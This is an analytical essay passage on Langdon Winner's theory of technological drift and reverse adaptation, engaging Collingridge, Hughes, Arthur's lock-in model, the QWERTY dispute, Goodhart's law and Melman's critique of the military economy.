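Calling all these results unintended consequences suggests that nobody could have foreseen them. Winner thinks many of them could have been foreseen, though not all.

Some effects cannot be foreseen, an idea he traces back to Solon of Athens, who warned that no one can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. Hannah Arendt's explanation was that an action sets off reactions that set off further reactions, so it has no definite end at which someone could add up the results. The effects of a technology are also hard to foresee because they depend on what other people decide to do with it. A chemist can in principle work out what a pesticide will do to a fish. But when Poulsen invented the magnetic tape recorder, he could not have foreseen all its uses, because other people had not yet thought of them.

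Other effects are easy to foresee, yet nobody limits them. Winner's example is city noise. Anyone could have measured the rising level and acted before it became a health hazard. He calls such effects "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them.

To call the noise of an urban motorway "not not intended" is to say that its builders neither wanted the noise nor tried to avoid it. They would have built the same road if it were silent, but if they had meant to keep the neighbourhood quiet, they would have put up barriers or chosen another route. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that they wanted the noise, which is more than the evidence supports. The weaker reading is enough to make the noise something they could have dealt with and didn't.

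Winner then makes the bolder claim that, across modern culture as a whole, technology is most productive when nobody foresees or controls its full range of results, and that people have known this for two hundred years. They welcome an invention partly for uses that no one has yet imagined, and accept the bad surprises to get the good ones. Someone who insisted on knowing in advance what the computer would do to civilised life would never have built it. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism", in which people willingly commit to a process and then have to live with whatever comes out of it.

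The paradox is milder than it sounds, since a person can freely enter a lottery without choosing the number that comes up. It is harder to say who made the commitment. Winner writes that "we are committed to following a drift", but a few pages earlier he complains that nobody consulted us about the supertankers. Investors and engineers may have accepted the bargain he describes, but it is hard to find a point at which a Skolt family with thirty reindeer accepted it.

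### Technology assessment and Collingridge's dilemma

By the time Winner wrote, some people were already proposing a remedy called technology assessment. Researchers would study the likely effects of new technologies and publish their findings in advance, and government agencies would encourage the people affected to take part in the decision. In a report supporting it, Harvey Brooks, Herbert Simon and others observed that people presume a technological trend harmless until someone proves otherwise. They blamed this on the absence of any group whose job is to make the strongest case against the trend.

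Winner calls the idea one of liberalism's "marvelous patch jobs" and doubts that more data can repair what he considers confused notions of choice and control. He also points out that the assessors had accepted limits on what they could recommend. A National Academy of Sciences report repeatedly assured readers that its aim was not to curb or restrain technology. If no finding can lead to restraint, a correct forecast of harm is of little use. This is a good reason to doubt that people would act on an assessment, but it doesn't show that the assessments would be wrong. A society less attached to progress might make better use of them.

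David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a more precise difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

An invented example shows how technological drift can trap people who make no mistakes. Suppose a district can restrict a new machine at a cost of 1 while few people own it, or 50 once everybody does, and the machine may do harm worth 30. Early on, the district puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent. The expected harm is then 0.6 (2 per cent of 30), which is less than the cost of restriction, so the district waits. Later the harm is certain, but preventing it would cost 50, so the district still does not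 restrict the machine. It ends up with harm of 30 that it could have prevented for 1, although both decisions were sensible.

The district could improve its forecast or reduce the cost of later restriction. A better forecast would help if it raised the estimated chance of harm above 1 in 30. Early restriction would then be worth its cost, even if the forecast were far from certain. If the cost of later restriction fell from 50 to 10, the district could afford to wait. Collingridge trusted the second approach more. He thought that people can seldom predict a technology's social effects, and should therefore prefer technologies they can still change after finding out they were wrong.

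### Whether drift is only ignorance

A sceptic might say that drift is only ignorance. On this view, it happens because people do not know what a technology will do, and it will gradually disappear as better forecasting helps them make better choices.

Much of this is right. In Winner's own example of city noise, a little attention would have been enough. People can also learn from those who adopt a technology before them. Early in 1963 the herders of Muddusjärvi, to the south, invited the Kaldoaivi leaders to demonstrate their snowmobiles at a roundup. Müller-Wille and Pelto describe how the southern herders, many of them Skolts, combined snowmobiles, skis and dogs to suit their forests and steep hills, which were unlike Kaldoaivi's open country. But the demonstration could only show them how snowmobiles affected a roundup, since nobody could yet see how they would affect the ownership of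 reindeer.

Suppose, though, that in 1962 every herder had received a perfect forecast, including the names of the families who would lose their herds. The four wealthy men would still have gained by buying machines. A poorer herder who refused on principle would have been left on skis among neighbours with machines, and would probably have dropped out sooner. Each of them could have foreseen the result and still had good reason to help bring it about. This would not be drift in the full sense, because everyone would have seen the result coming, but nobody would have chosen it as a whole.

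To use the forecast, the herders would have needed a way to decide together, for instance to limit the number of machines or to share them. This was conceivable, since each district already had a limit on its reindeer, which in Kaldoaivi was 7,500 from 1965. The herding association was the natural body to propose such a rule, and the first four buyers were among its most influential members.

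## The technological imperative and lock-in

Winner argues that whoever adopts a means must also supply the "means to the means", and he calls these requirements technological imperatives. A herder who bought a snowmobile, for example, also had to find petrol, spare parts and somebody who could mend an engine. The snowmobile would not have run without petrol. The reindeer going wild was a side effect, because the snowmobile would have run just as well if they had stayed tame.

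Some of these requirements are other technologies and organisations, which is what Ellul called the linking together of techniques. Others are resources. Winner remarks that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them.

A technological imperative is the rule that if you want a result and have chosen a device to get it, you must supply everything the device needs to work. Otherwise you get no result or the wrong one. Winner stresses that this involves no occult force, and that having a child commits parents in much the same way. Kant called commands of this form hypothetical, because they bind only people who want the end. A person can always escape a technological imperative by giving up the device or the result, so its strength depends on how much the person would lose by doing so.

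### From coal to railways

Winner's main example comes from David Landes, a historian of the industrial revolution. Textile manufacturers adopted machines that needed a lot of power, so they needed steam engines and coal. The engines and machines needed iron, and ironmaking used more coal and more power. Steam also made factory cities possible, and their mills, water pipes and sewers used still more iron. All these industries had to move heavy goods over long distances, which gave people a reason to build railways and steamships. These used more iron and coal and opened new markets for the factories.

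The chain Landes describes includes both needs and opportunities, and the imperative covers only the needs. A steam engine stops when the fuel runs out, so fuel is strictly a requirement. Steam made the factory city possible but did not require it, since manufacturers could have kept their mills in the country. They did need to move goods in bulk, but canals and coastal ships already allowed that. The railway was better, but building it was a further choice.

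Even a strict need can usually be met in several ways. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) gives the example of grain. Once railways carried it in bulk, merchants needed a way to store and sell it on that scale. Chicago used the grain elevator and the futures market, but other institutions would have worked roughly as well. Similarly, every country that adopted cars had to supply fuel, roads, repair shops and traffic law, but the historian Thomas Hughes points out in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that Europeans in the 1950s taxed horsepower and drove small cars while Americans drove large ones.

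Winner is more persuasive about why people seldom escape an imperative by giving up the technology. They often learn what it requires only after they have adopted it, so that "even the most clear-sighted choices may be blind ones". When a town welcomes its first cars, it does not also decide whether to build a ring road. By the time it needs one, people have taken jobs and built houses that they can reach only by driving. The imperative also becomes a moral standard. When people depend on electricity for the necessities of life, anybody who opposes a new power station looks malicious, stupid or mad. Winner sums up this attitude as a duty to build as many power stations as the need requires. But a town that is short of electricity can also reduce demand by raising the price or insulating its houses.

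Winner draws on the economist W. W. Rostow to extend the imperative to whole societies. Rostow held that in a modernising country, warm family ties must partly give way to impersonal systems that judge people by their performance. Governments that believe this rebuild their institutions for industries they do not yet have, and Winner observes that the effects then come before the cause. Rostow's "must" is much weaker than an engine's need for fuel, since it is far from obvious that a steelworks would stop running if its managers hired their relatives.

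The technological imperative concerns what else a choice requires once somebody has made it. People sometimes confuse it with the slogan that whatever can be done will be done, which implies that somebody was bound to make the choice. Winner quotes an enthusiast for rapid innovation who, in the spirit of the slogan, called a restricted technology "a contradiction in terms". A hospital that transplants hearts needs donors, but that does not mean any hospital had to start transplanting hearts. People have given up several workable technologies, and even one such case would refute the slogan. Its defenders would need some further reason why somebody always goes ahead, such as rivalry between states or firms.

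### Technological momentum

Hughes used the term technological momentum to describe how a system becomes harder to redirect as it ages. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) traces the idea through twenty-five years of his work. In its fullest version, a system has mass (its machines and structures), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). It also gains momentum from people with skills specific to it, and from the companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools that have grown up around it. Hughes thought that society mostly shapes a young system, and that the system does more to shape society once it matures.

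Hughes's evidence for the first half of this claim comes from electric power. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. In Chicago, a few large power stations supplied a single cheap system. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, working at 10 different frequencies, and a Londoner might use one kind of electricity at breakfast, another at the office and a third at home. Costs were high, and people used little electricity.

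British engineers were as well trained as their American and German colleagues, and their small stations were very well designed. The cause was political. From 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, which could not have regulated or bought a system that spread beyond their borders. The engineers complained that these boundaries were mostly "of medieval ecclesiastical origin". London's case is good evidence against the view that a technology determines its own form, since the same dynamos and transformers were for sale in both cities. It also shows that political control made electricity more expensive for Londoners.

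Hughes's example of the mature phase was a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The American government began it in 1918 to power nitrate plants for the war, which ended before the plants could produce anything. According to the Tennessee Valley Authority, or TVA, the government was left with a stranded asset worth $130 million. Henry Ford offered $5 million for the nitrate plants and the power, and planned a giant industrial city on the site. Senator George Norris fought for years to keep the dam in public hands, and in 1933 President Roosevelt created the TVA to run it. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wilson Dam and Reservoir* recounts that the dam then became the cornerstone of the agency's plan for the whole Tennessee River. Hughes compared the dam to a magnetic field that attracted projects suited to it. The comparison is apt in that the dam's existence made it very likely that somebody would find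 a use for it. But Ford's city and a public river authority were very different uses, and politicians took fifteen years to decide between them.

Hughes denied that large systems become autonomous, and in his last essay on the subject he wrote that momentum is "not irresistible". He had sounded more fatalistic in 1969, when he used momentum to explain why the German chemical company IG Farben cooperated with the Nazis. The company had built a huge plant at Leuna to make petrol from coal, the depression ruined the market for that petrol, and the Nazi government, which was rearming, was the obvious customer. This explains why the directors were tempted to cooperate, but they could still have closed the plant and taken the loss.

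Nobody has a way to measure momentum in Hughes's sense, so a historian risks arguing in a circle by inferring that a system had momentum because it lasted, then saying it lasted because of its momentum. The idea explains something only if the historian can identify separate reasons people had for carrying on, such as debts on a plant or skills that were worthless elsewhere.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

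The economist W. Brian Arthur identified one such reason: a technology often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Economists found the idea hard to accept. According to IIASA, the research institute where he first wrote it up, the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to be published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half have a taste for A and half for B. Each person adopts whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it. That worth depends on the person's own taste and rises with the number of people who have already adopted the technology, perhaps because its makers have learned from experience or because more workshops can repair it.

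Consider somebody who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be what A and B are worth to this person before anyone has adopted either, so that *b* is larger than *a*. Let *r* be the benefit that each earlier adopter adds, and suppose that *m* people have already chosen A and *n* have chosen B. Then A is worth *a* + *rm* and B is worth *b* + *rn*. This person chooses A if

*a* + *rm* > *b* + *rn*,

which is the same as

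*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*)/*r*.

People who prefer B choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by the benefit each adopter adds.

Suppose someone who prefers B values it at 3 and A at 1, a taste gap of 2, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The barrier is then 2/0.5 = 4. If 11 people have chosen A and 7 have chosen B, A's lead is exactly 4 and both technologies are worth 6.5 to this person, who still takes B if we assume that people follow their own taste in a tie. If 12 people have chosen A, it is worth 7 and B is still worth 6.5, so this person takes A. People who prefer A would take it anyway, so everybody chooses A from then on, and each choice lengthens its lead. If people who prefer A have the same taste gap, the market locks in to B in the same way when B's lead exceeds 4.

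Until one technology gets that far ahead, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Wherever the lead stands between the barriers, nine arrivals of the same kind in a row will push it past one of them. The chance that any given nine arrivals are all of the same kind is only 1 in 256, but as arrivals continue, the probability of never getting such a run falls to zero. Lock-in is therefore certain, and it usually comes fairly soon, after 25 adopters on average if the two technologies start level.

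Which technology becomes locked in is not certain in advance. From a level start, each has an even chance of winning. If the first two people to choose happen to prefer technology A, its chance rises to 70 per cent. Even someone who knew everything about both technologies and everybody's tastes could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which people would choose. If earlier adopters added no benefit, people would follow their own tastes, the market would settle near an even split, and the first two choices would soon stop mattering. With increasing returns, small events "are not always averaged away", as Arthur writes in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

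The worse technology can win for the same reason. Suppose the benefit is still 0.5, but people who prefer B now have a taste gap of 3, while people who prefer A have a gap of only 1. If everybody used B instead of A, half would gain 3 and half would lose 1, so the average person would be better off by 1. The market locks in to A when A's lead exceeds 6 and to B when B's lead exceeds 2, so B usually wins, but A still wins three times in ten.

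Ordinary decisions are enough to produce lock-in, even though nobody chooses that outcome. Each adopter makes a sensible choice between two technologies, and one of them disappears without anyone deciding that it should. Snowmobiles spread in a similar way, but their early buyers also made the old way of herding harder.

Whether lock-in is certain depends on the assumptions. If the benefit stopped growing after the fourth adopter, it could never exceed 2. That would not outweigh a taste gap of 2, so both technologies would survive. This version also assumes that nobody owns A or B. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply to the first customers to build up a lead, and the result would then be the company's deliberate act.

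### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the market settled on the wrong layout too early and then stuck with it. AcaWiki's *Clio and the economics of QWERTY* lists the three conditions he thought responsible: typists' training and office machines had to match (technical interrelatedness), a layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it (economies of scale), and typists could not easily unlearn it (quasi-irreversibility). Offices therefore bought machines with the layout typists knew, which led new typists to learn it too.

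The claim that QWERTY was the wrong layout depends on a comparison with one that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s, which put common letters under the strongest fingers. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, he estimated that an average typist's fingers travelled 12 to 20 miles on a QWERTY keyboard and would travel about one mile typing the same text on his. A 1944 United States Navy study reported that typists who retrained on his layout became up to 75 per cent faster.

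In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the records and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They pointed out that the Navy had compared dissimilar groups and measured them differently. It used the Dvorak typists' speeds on their first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY typists' speeds over the first four days and the last four. Because the typists were improving, averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed, which understated its progress.

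A government test in 1956, by contrast, found no advantage for Dvorak. Earle Strong retrained ten QWERTY typists on the Dvorak layout, and *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then compared them with a matched group who stayed with QWERTY, as both groups trained further. Critics have accused Strong of bias too, in favour of QWERTY, and with ten people in each group he could easily have missed a small difference. The economist Ricard Torres argued in 2013 that Dvorak does have definite advantages. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient answers to the problems their users faced.

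Employers' failure to switch is another reason to doubt that Dvorak has a large advantage. Lock-in does not explain it well. A letter looks the same whichever keyboard produced it, so an office with its own typists could switch without waiting for anybody else. Even if retraining took 100 hours and made a typist only 5 per cent faster, the employer would get the time back after 2,000 hours of typing, which is about a year's full-time work. If the gain had been anywhere near 75 per cent, some large employer would probably have switched.

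*Typing Errors* (1996), also by Liebowitz and Margolis and published in *Reason*, separates two ideas that are often confused in discussions of QWERTY. The first, which nobody disputes, is that the past influences the future because some things last. The second is that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak, its survival is evidence only for the first, because typists would have had no reason to switch even if they could. David continued to defend path dependence, arguing in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that its implications for policy are subtler than his critics had presumed. The dispute does not refute Arthur's model, which does not depend on the typewriter example. But QWERTY is the standard example of a market locked in to a worse technology, and its weakness as an example is some reason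 to doubt that such cases are common.

### Breaking a lock-in

Arthur warns in his abstract that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo a lock-in. In the worked example, one possible reason is that each further adopter of A adds 0.5 to the subsidy needed to make people who prefer B choose it again. The subsidy has to exceed 0.5 when A leads by 5, and 23 (0.5 × 50, less the taste gap of 2) when A leads by 50.

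When a technology's value depends on how many people are using it now, getting users to agree to switch together can cost much less than subsidizing the switch. Imagine 100 people who all use A, each of whom gets a benefit of 0.5 from every other user of the same technology. Each would value B at 2 more than A if it had as many users. A person who switches alone gains 2 but loses 49.5. If they all switch on the same day, each gains 2, before paying for new equipment and training. If those cost more than 2 per person, they would be right to stay with A.

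Railway gauges have this structure. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of its connecting lines use it too. Most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, a few inches wider than the northern standard, so freight and passengers often had to change trains where the lines met. No southern company could gain much by converting alone, since it would have cut itself off from its neighbours. In 1886 the companies agreed on a date, and on 31 May and 1 June their workers moved one rail inwards on thousands of miles of track. Coordination was easier because there were few enough companies to negotiate and each expected to profit from the through traffic. Car owners who live a long drive from work are far more numerous, and they would need a government to organise anything similar.

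## Reverse adaptation

A technological imperative does not change people's goals. A driver who finds that she needs petrol and a ring road still only wants to get to work. But Winner thinks the goals often change too. He calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

The tool-use view assumes the opposite, that people start from an end and judge the result by it. In a large system, hardly anyone follows the process all the way through. An electricity company's customers, for example, had no part in deciding what the system was for or how to build it, and they deal with it only when the current arrives.

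### Efficiency, devices and tests

According to Winner, people who have to be quick, accurate and productive at work begin to apply the same standards to leisure, learning and conversation, where they would once have thought them out of place. He gives the example of the speed-reading courses associated with Evelyn Wood, which aimed at more words per minute and better comprehension. Nietzsche had advised readers to go for a walk and think over what they found in a book, which counts as lost time if reading is measured in words per minute.

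A person can take such a course without changing her ends. A lawyer with 400 pages to read by Monday is using speed reading as a tool. Her ends have changed if she then reads poems the same way and thinks she has read them well because she finished quickly.

Winner has two explanations of how these standards spread. One comes from Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans and described a "technological ego", the part of the personality that solves problems and measures, which dominates play, fantasy and feeling. The other is that institutions arrange decisions so that only arguments about means can affect them. As Ellul described it, people assume they already know what happiness or liberty is, stop discussing it and put their effort into finding better techniques. Keniston's subjects were unusual by definition, so they can't show how common the condition is. The claim about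 institutions is easier to check, since one can read a planning committee's minutes and see which arguments changed its decisions.

General needs also turn into needs for particular devices. The wish to move about becomes the wish for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Anyone who wants the device also has to want the network it depends on. Winner remarks that he votes for Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, every time he switches on his typewriter.

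Some apparent reverse adaptation is only the technological imperative. A woman in a distant suburb who says she needs a car is usually right, given where the roads and shops are, and she still wants it to get to the shops. One test of whether her end has changed would be to offer her a bus that was just as quick, cheap and convenient. If she took it, the car was only a means. Winner doesn't separate the two cases, so he probably counts too many people as having adapted.

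His best example for individuals is the college entrance test. American students applying to college sat tests from the College Entrance Examination Board, which a computer scored from the squares they had pencilled in. Many spent most of their last school year practising for them. The tests required no writing, and in January 1976 Albert Sims, a vice-president of the board, relayed a warning from teachers that writing therefore "won't be valued in the schools". Winner concludes that such a measure is self-fulfilling, because schools come to teach whatever it can detect.

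This was a worry rather than a finding, since Winner gives no figures for how well students wrote before and after. The newspaper report he cites, headlined "Writing Test for College is Urged", also shows that people had noticed the problem and proposed a remedy.

American law schools provide stronger evidence. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who examined what happened after the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank the schools. Until then, some schools had specialised in research, some in corporate law and others in serving poor communities. The rankings depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept to an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their missions.

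The deans who did this may have kept their old values and had no choice. Some applicants had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers cared about it, but Espeland and Sauder found that most seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when someone adopts a simplified version of a value from outside, usually a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own case. He also cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments became very keen to raise their rank although no reward depended on it, so incentives are a less likely explanation there.

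Value capture is broader than reverse adaptation, because the number can come from something other than a technology. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen says it happens to people who are "near a technology or an institution". He also supplies a criterion that Winner lacks. Someone who counts her steps to get fit is still using the step counter as a tool if she asks every few months whether she feels better, and would stop if she didn't. Nguyen describes a couple who had stopped asking, and who wouldn't go to the opera on a European holiday because it involved too few steps.

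### Five patterns in large systems

Winner's argument about large systems starts from interdependence. A car factory stops if the steel doesn't arrive, so its managers use planning to control whatever they would otherwise have to wait for. The public is also a source of uncertainty, because it can change its mind about what it wants, and Winner argues that managers end up treating the system's purposes as one more input to plan. He often writes as if the system made the decisions, though he grants that people are thinking and acting in it throughout.

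Winner describes five patterns of reverse adaptation, beginning with control of markets. In textbook economics, independent buyers determine what firms produce. The economist Galbraith described three ways large firms avoid this: they buy their suppliers and outlets, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities. His examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel. Winner thought it nostalgic or utopian to suppose that markets could still control such companies. That was premature, since General Motors went bankrupt in 2009 after losing customers to foreign carmakers for decades. The American government then rescued it, largely to save jobs, which fits Winner's general argument better.

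Companies and agencies also influence the politics that should regulate them. Winner mentions the millions Standard Oil spent fighting pollution laws, and the food additives that the Food and Drug Administration let companies use without proper tests. He thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers. The navy's programme to put ballistic missiles on submarines is a well-documented case. Its managers were famous for a planning method called PERT, the program evaluation and review technique. According to the Navy Department Library, Harvey Sapolsky found that PERT had no bearing on how they developed the missile. When Admiral Raborn, who ran the programme, wanted to check on progress, he telephoned the engineers or flew out to see them. PERT did help keep the Navy Department and Congress from looking too closely. But the managers were protecting their original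 purpose, so the case shows how people can escape supervision, not how their ends change.

A third pattern appears when an organisation has achieved its purpose. After putting men on the Moon, NASA had to find new reasons to exist. Winner lists its next proposals, including a space shuttle, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. He says the basic argument for every project was that nobody should break up the aerospace team. Aircraft companies argued similarly that even if the country did not need another bomber, they needed the contract, and Seattle or Los Angeles depended on them.

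Winner turns this into the hypothesis that if society considers a system important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its real value. One of his examples is the American supersonic airliner, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971. NASA got its shuttle but no expedition to Mars. He could answer that Boeing didn't need the airliner to survive, and NASA didn't need the Mars expedition. That may be so, but then the hypothesis yields no predictions until someone can say beforehand which projects an organisation needs to survive.

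Military contracts are a better example of reverse adaptation. *Pentagon Capitalism*, Melman's 1970 book, discusses the TFX warplane, later the F-111. General Dynamics had lost about $400 million on its Convair aircraft and badly needed the order. Melman considered Boeing's bid much better, but the Pentagon chose General Dynamics, in his view to keep the company available for later work. The end of the Cold War removed the main reason for much of this industry, but The American Prospect (2001) described how large contractors, the Pentagon and Congress still resisted even modest moves towards civilian production.

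Producers can also shape the needs they serve, chiefly by advertising. Winner refuses to call the resulting needs false, because a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one. But he objects that the want is not independent, since it arose largely because a system outside the man "needed that need to be needed". He considers the objection that people have always wanted what their society happened to make, and replies that firms now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did before. Firms probably do make a more deliberate effort, but he has no evidence of how well it works. An advertisement for deodorant may persuade people that they need deodorant, or only to change brands.

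The last pattern is the discovery of a crisis. When support for growth is weakening, managers can publicise a threat or a shortage that only growth will cure. Winner accuses the Department of Defense of keeping several threats in reserve, so that whenever Congress lost interest in new weapons, new intelligence revealed a "gap". This tactic works best when the armed forces of two countries can each cite the other as the threat. Melman calculated in *Pentagon Capitalism* that by 1963 the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union's population and industrial centres 1,250 times over, even if half its warheads had failed to arrive. If he was even roughly right, no gap in the number of warheads could have mattered much.

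A shortage is harder for outsiders to judge. Winner suggests that managers may, without lying, report only the facts that suit them. Since managers have most of the facts, other people can see that supplies are short but not whether there is another way to deal with the shortage. He gives the energy crisis of the 1970s as an example. He is right to allow that a shortage may be real, since Arab oil producers had cut their output in 1973.

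Power companies combined the last two patterns, and he calls the result "double" reverse adaptation. They spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity, while warning the public of an energy crisis. A company could have had good reason to do both. Suppose a regulator lets it earn 10 per cent a year on what it invests in plant, and it can raise money at 7 per cent. A new $100 million power station yields a surplus of $3 million a year, provided the regulator agrees that people need it. Advertising creates the demand and the warning helps to get the station approved, so if both cost a total of $1 million a year, the company is $2 million a year better off.

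Winner predicts that reverse adaptation will become more common as large systems take over more of social life. He does not say that such systems always behave this way, or that it is always wrong when they do.

### Merton, Goodhart and regulatory capture

Reverse adaptation partly overlaps with several better-known ideas. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described a displacement of goals in bureaucracies. An office works well only if its staff follow the rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel strongly about the rules. In time they care about the rules for their own sake and cannot cope with cases the rules did not foresee. For example, the American authorities held up the citizenship of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole, because he had spent part of the required five years of residence outside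 the United States, on Byrd's expedition.

In individuals this is very close to reverse adaptation. Merton himself wrote that technique "turns means into ends", in a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes in introducing Winner's book. The difference is clearer in organisations. The officials who delayed Balchen's papers kept naturalisation's original purpose but served it badly because they were inflexible, whereas NASA's planners proposed one new purpose after another so that they could keep the organisation they had.

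Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is about what happens to the measure, whereas reverse adaptation is a change in what people want. Suppose a law school dean thinks the rankings are foolish but admits students for their test scores to climb them. He makes the rankings less informative, but his own ends stay the same. The speed reader's problem is that she has come to care about her count of words per minute, even if the count is perfectly accurate.

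Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to dominate the agency that regulates it. Most of what Winner says about political influence describes this, and "capture" is the more exact word for it. In capture, only the regulator's conduct changes, while the company wants profit throughout. Reverse adaptation adds that the public's goals change too, so that voters come to see the company's growth as something the country needs. Reverse adaptation can also happen where there is no regulator, as with the garage door opener.

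### Technocracy without an elite

Ellul expected technical systems to merge until a single state, run by technicians, coordinated them all. Winner thinks this contradicts the rest of the theory. If the people who run large systems are so good at controlling their surroundings, they will also be good at resisting a central planner. He expects power to spread out among the systems, whose managers ask the state for money and favourable laws without giving it control in return.

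Winner therefore gives technocracy a new meaning. Researchers had looked for a ruling class of experts and found mixed evidence, but his version does not require one. Technocracy exists when people in office face technological imperatives and reverse-adapted goals that seem so pressing that any intelligent and well-informed person would make much the same decision. A senator who knows no engineering can see that a shortage of electricity will close factories, and so can the voters, so they all regard building the power station as simply realistic.

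Agreement among informed people isn't enough to make a decision technocratic, since any competent minister would repair a dam that was about to burst. Winner adds the condition that the decision must serve existing technical arrangements more than an end people have chosen independently. The minister who repairs the dam does so to save the town below it. Her decision would meet Winner's condition if the town had long since moved away and she rebuilt the dam because the state had an office full of dam engineers.

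One of Winner's examples counts against his argument. While he was writing, it came out that the aircraft company Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. Winner observes that nobody listening to the earlier debates would have doubted that these countries had freely chosen to buy the planes. But if technical necessity had decided the purchases, the officials could not have chosen otherwise, and Lockheed would have had no reason to bribe them.

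### Melman's objection

Seymour Melman had this kind of fact in mind when he insisted that men can be captives only of other men. On his view, the five patterns describe firms and agencies pursuing their interests, and somebody in each is in control.

He named the controllers of the American arms industry. *Pentagon Capitalism* argues that Robert McNamara, as secretary of defense under President Kennedy, turned a loose alliance of officers, companies and legislators into something like the head office of a giant corporation. About 15,000 of its staff negotiated contracts, and another 40,000 checked that companies followed the rules. Contractors needed permission to subcontract work, and officials could order changes to their designs. By 1967, The New York Review of Books reports, contractors were using more than $5 billion worth of government-owned plant and equipment.

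Melman (1974), in *How the Military Economy Works*, also describes a decision that could have gone the other way. In 1964 Senator George McGovern and thirty other senators proposed a commission to plan how military industry could move to civilian work. The White House and senior Pentagon officials defeated the bill by pressuring Congress. "The system sought a mission" would be a poor description of this, because identifiable people blocked a definite alternative.

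Melman's explanation of why they did it is closer to Winner's than his objection suggests. He held that managers everywhere, in private firms and in government, prefer whatever preserves or extends their power to make decisions. He wrote in *Pentagon Capitalism* that the controlling factor was "not a personality, not a conspiracy" but the normal operation of the Pentagon's management. Two decades later, in *Military State Capitalism*, Melman (1991) argued that this form of economy had become dominant around the world regardless of ideology, history or culture. Winner cites Melman's book as evidence that aerospace firms look for new missions.

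Winner replies that putting different people in charge would not change the decision, because leaders of any class or with any interests "will be forced to take approximately the same steps" to maintain and extend the technology. He is answering Marxists, who see the power of a ruling class behind the patterns, but his reply also applies to Melman.

The Soviet Union is Winner's main evidence. On the eve of the October Revolution, Lenin wrote that workers could take over control of production within twenty-four hours, and that the engineers would work even better for them than for the capitalists. He expected technical progress eventually to abolish the division between mental and physical labour. Half a century later the country had industry, growth and a powerful army, but workers did not run the factories and the division of labour had become finer. Winner concludes that the technology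 the revolutionaries took over, or soon introduced, was one important reason. He also mentions war, economic crisis and the personalities of the leaders.

The Soviet case is a weak test of the reply, because the new rulers wanted much the same from the factories as the old owners had. In 1918 Lenin was already urging Russia to adopt the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American who had analysed workers' movements to make them more productive. The case shows that new owners who want maximum output will run a factory much as the old owners did, but not what people with other aims would have done. Many people who had other aims soon lost any say in how the factories were run.

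A better way to separate interest from necessity is to keep the equipment the same and change what people gain from their decisions. If the regulator in the earlier example paid the power company for every unit of electricity its customers saved, the company would have reason to advertise insulation instead of appliances, even with the same power stations and cables. Its engineers would still have to match supply to demand every second, because the grid fails otherwise. By this test, most of the five patterns look like the interests Melman described rather than technical necessities.

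But his account of managers leaves out politicians whose constituents depend on the industry. A congresswoman from Seattle who votes for a bomber may own no shares and care nothing for the Pentagon's power. She votes for it because thousands of her constituents build aircraft. They depend on the company because the industry has become so large and specialised, and her successor would face the same dependence. This is the strongest part of Winner's reply, but it shows only that the decision is hard to change, which is less than Winner claims. Congress could pay for retraining and new industries, as McGovern's commission might have recommended.

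Winner proposed a test of his theory but did not run it, writing that such tests were not his present purpose. He suggested that one could work out how much of the federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, follows the tool-use view and how much follows reverse adaptation. The test would have been hard to run, since a new fighter jet may both defend the country and keep a factory open, and somebody would have to decide how to divide its cost between the two.

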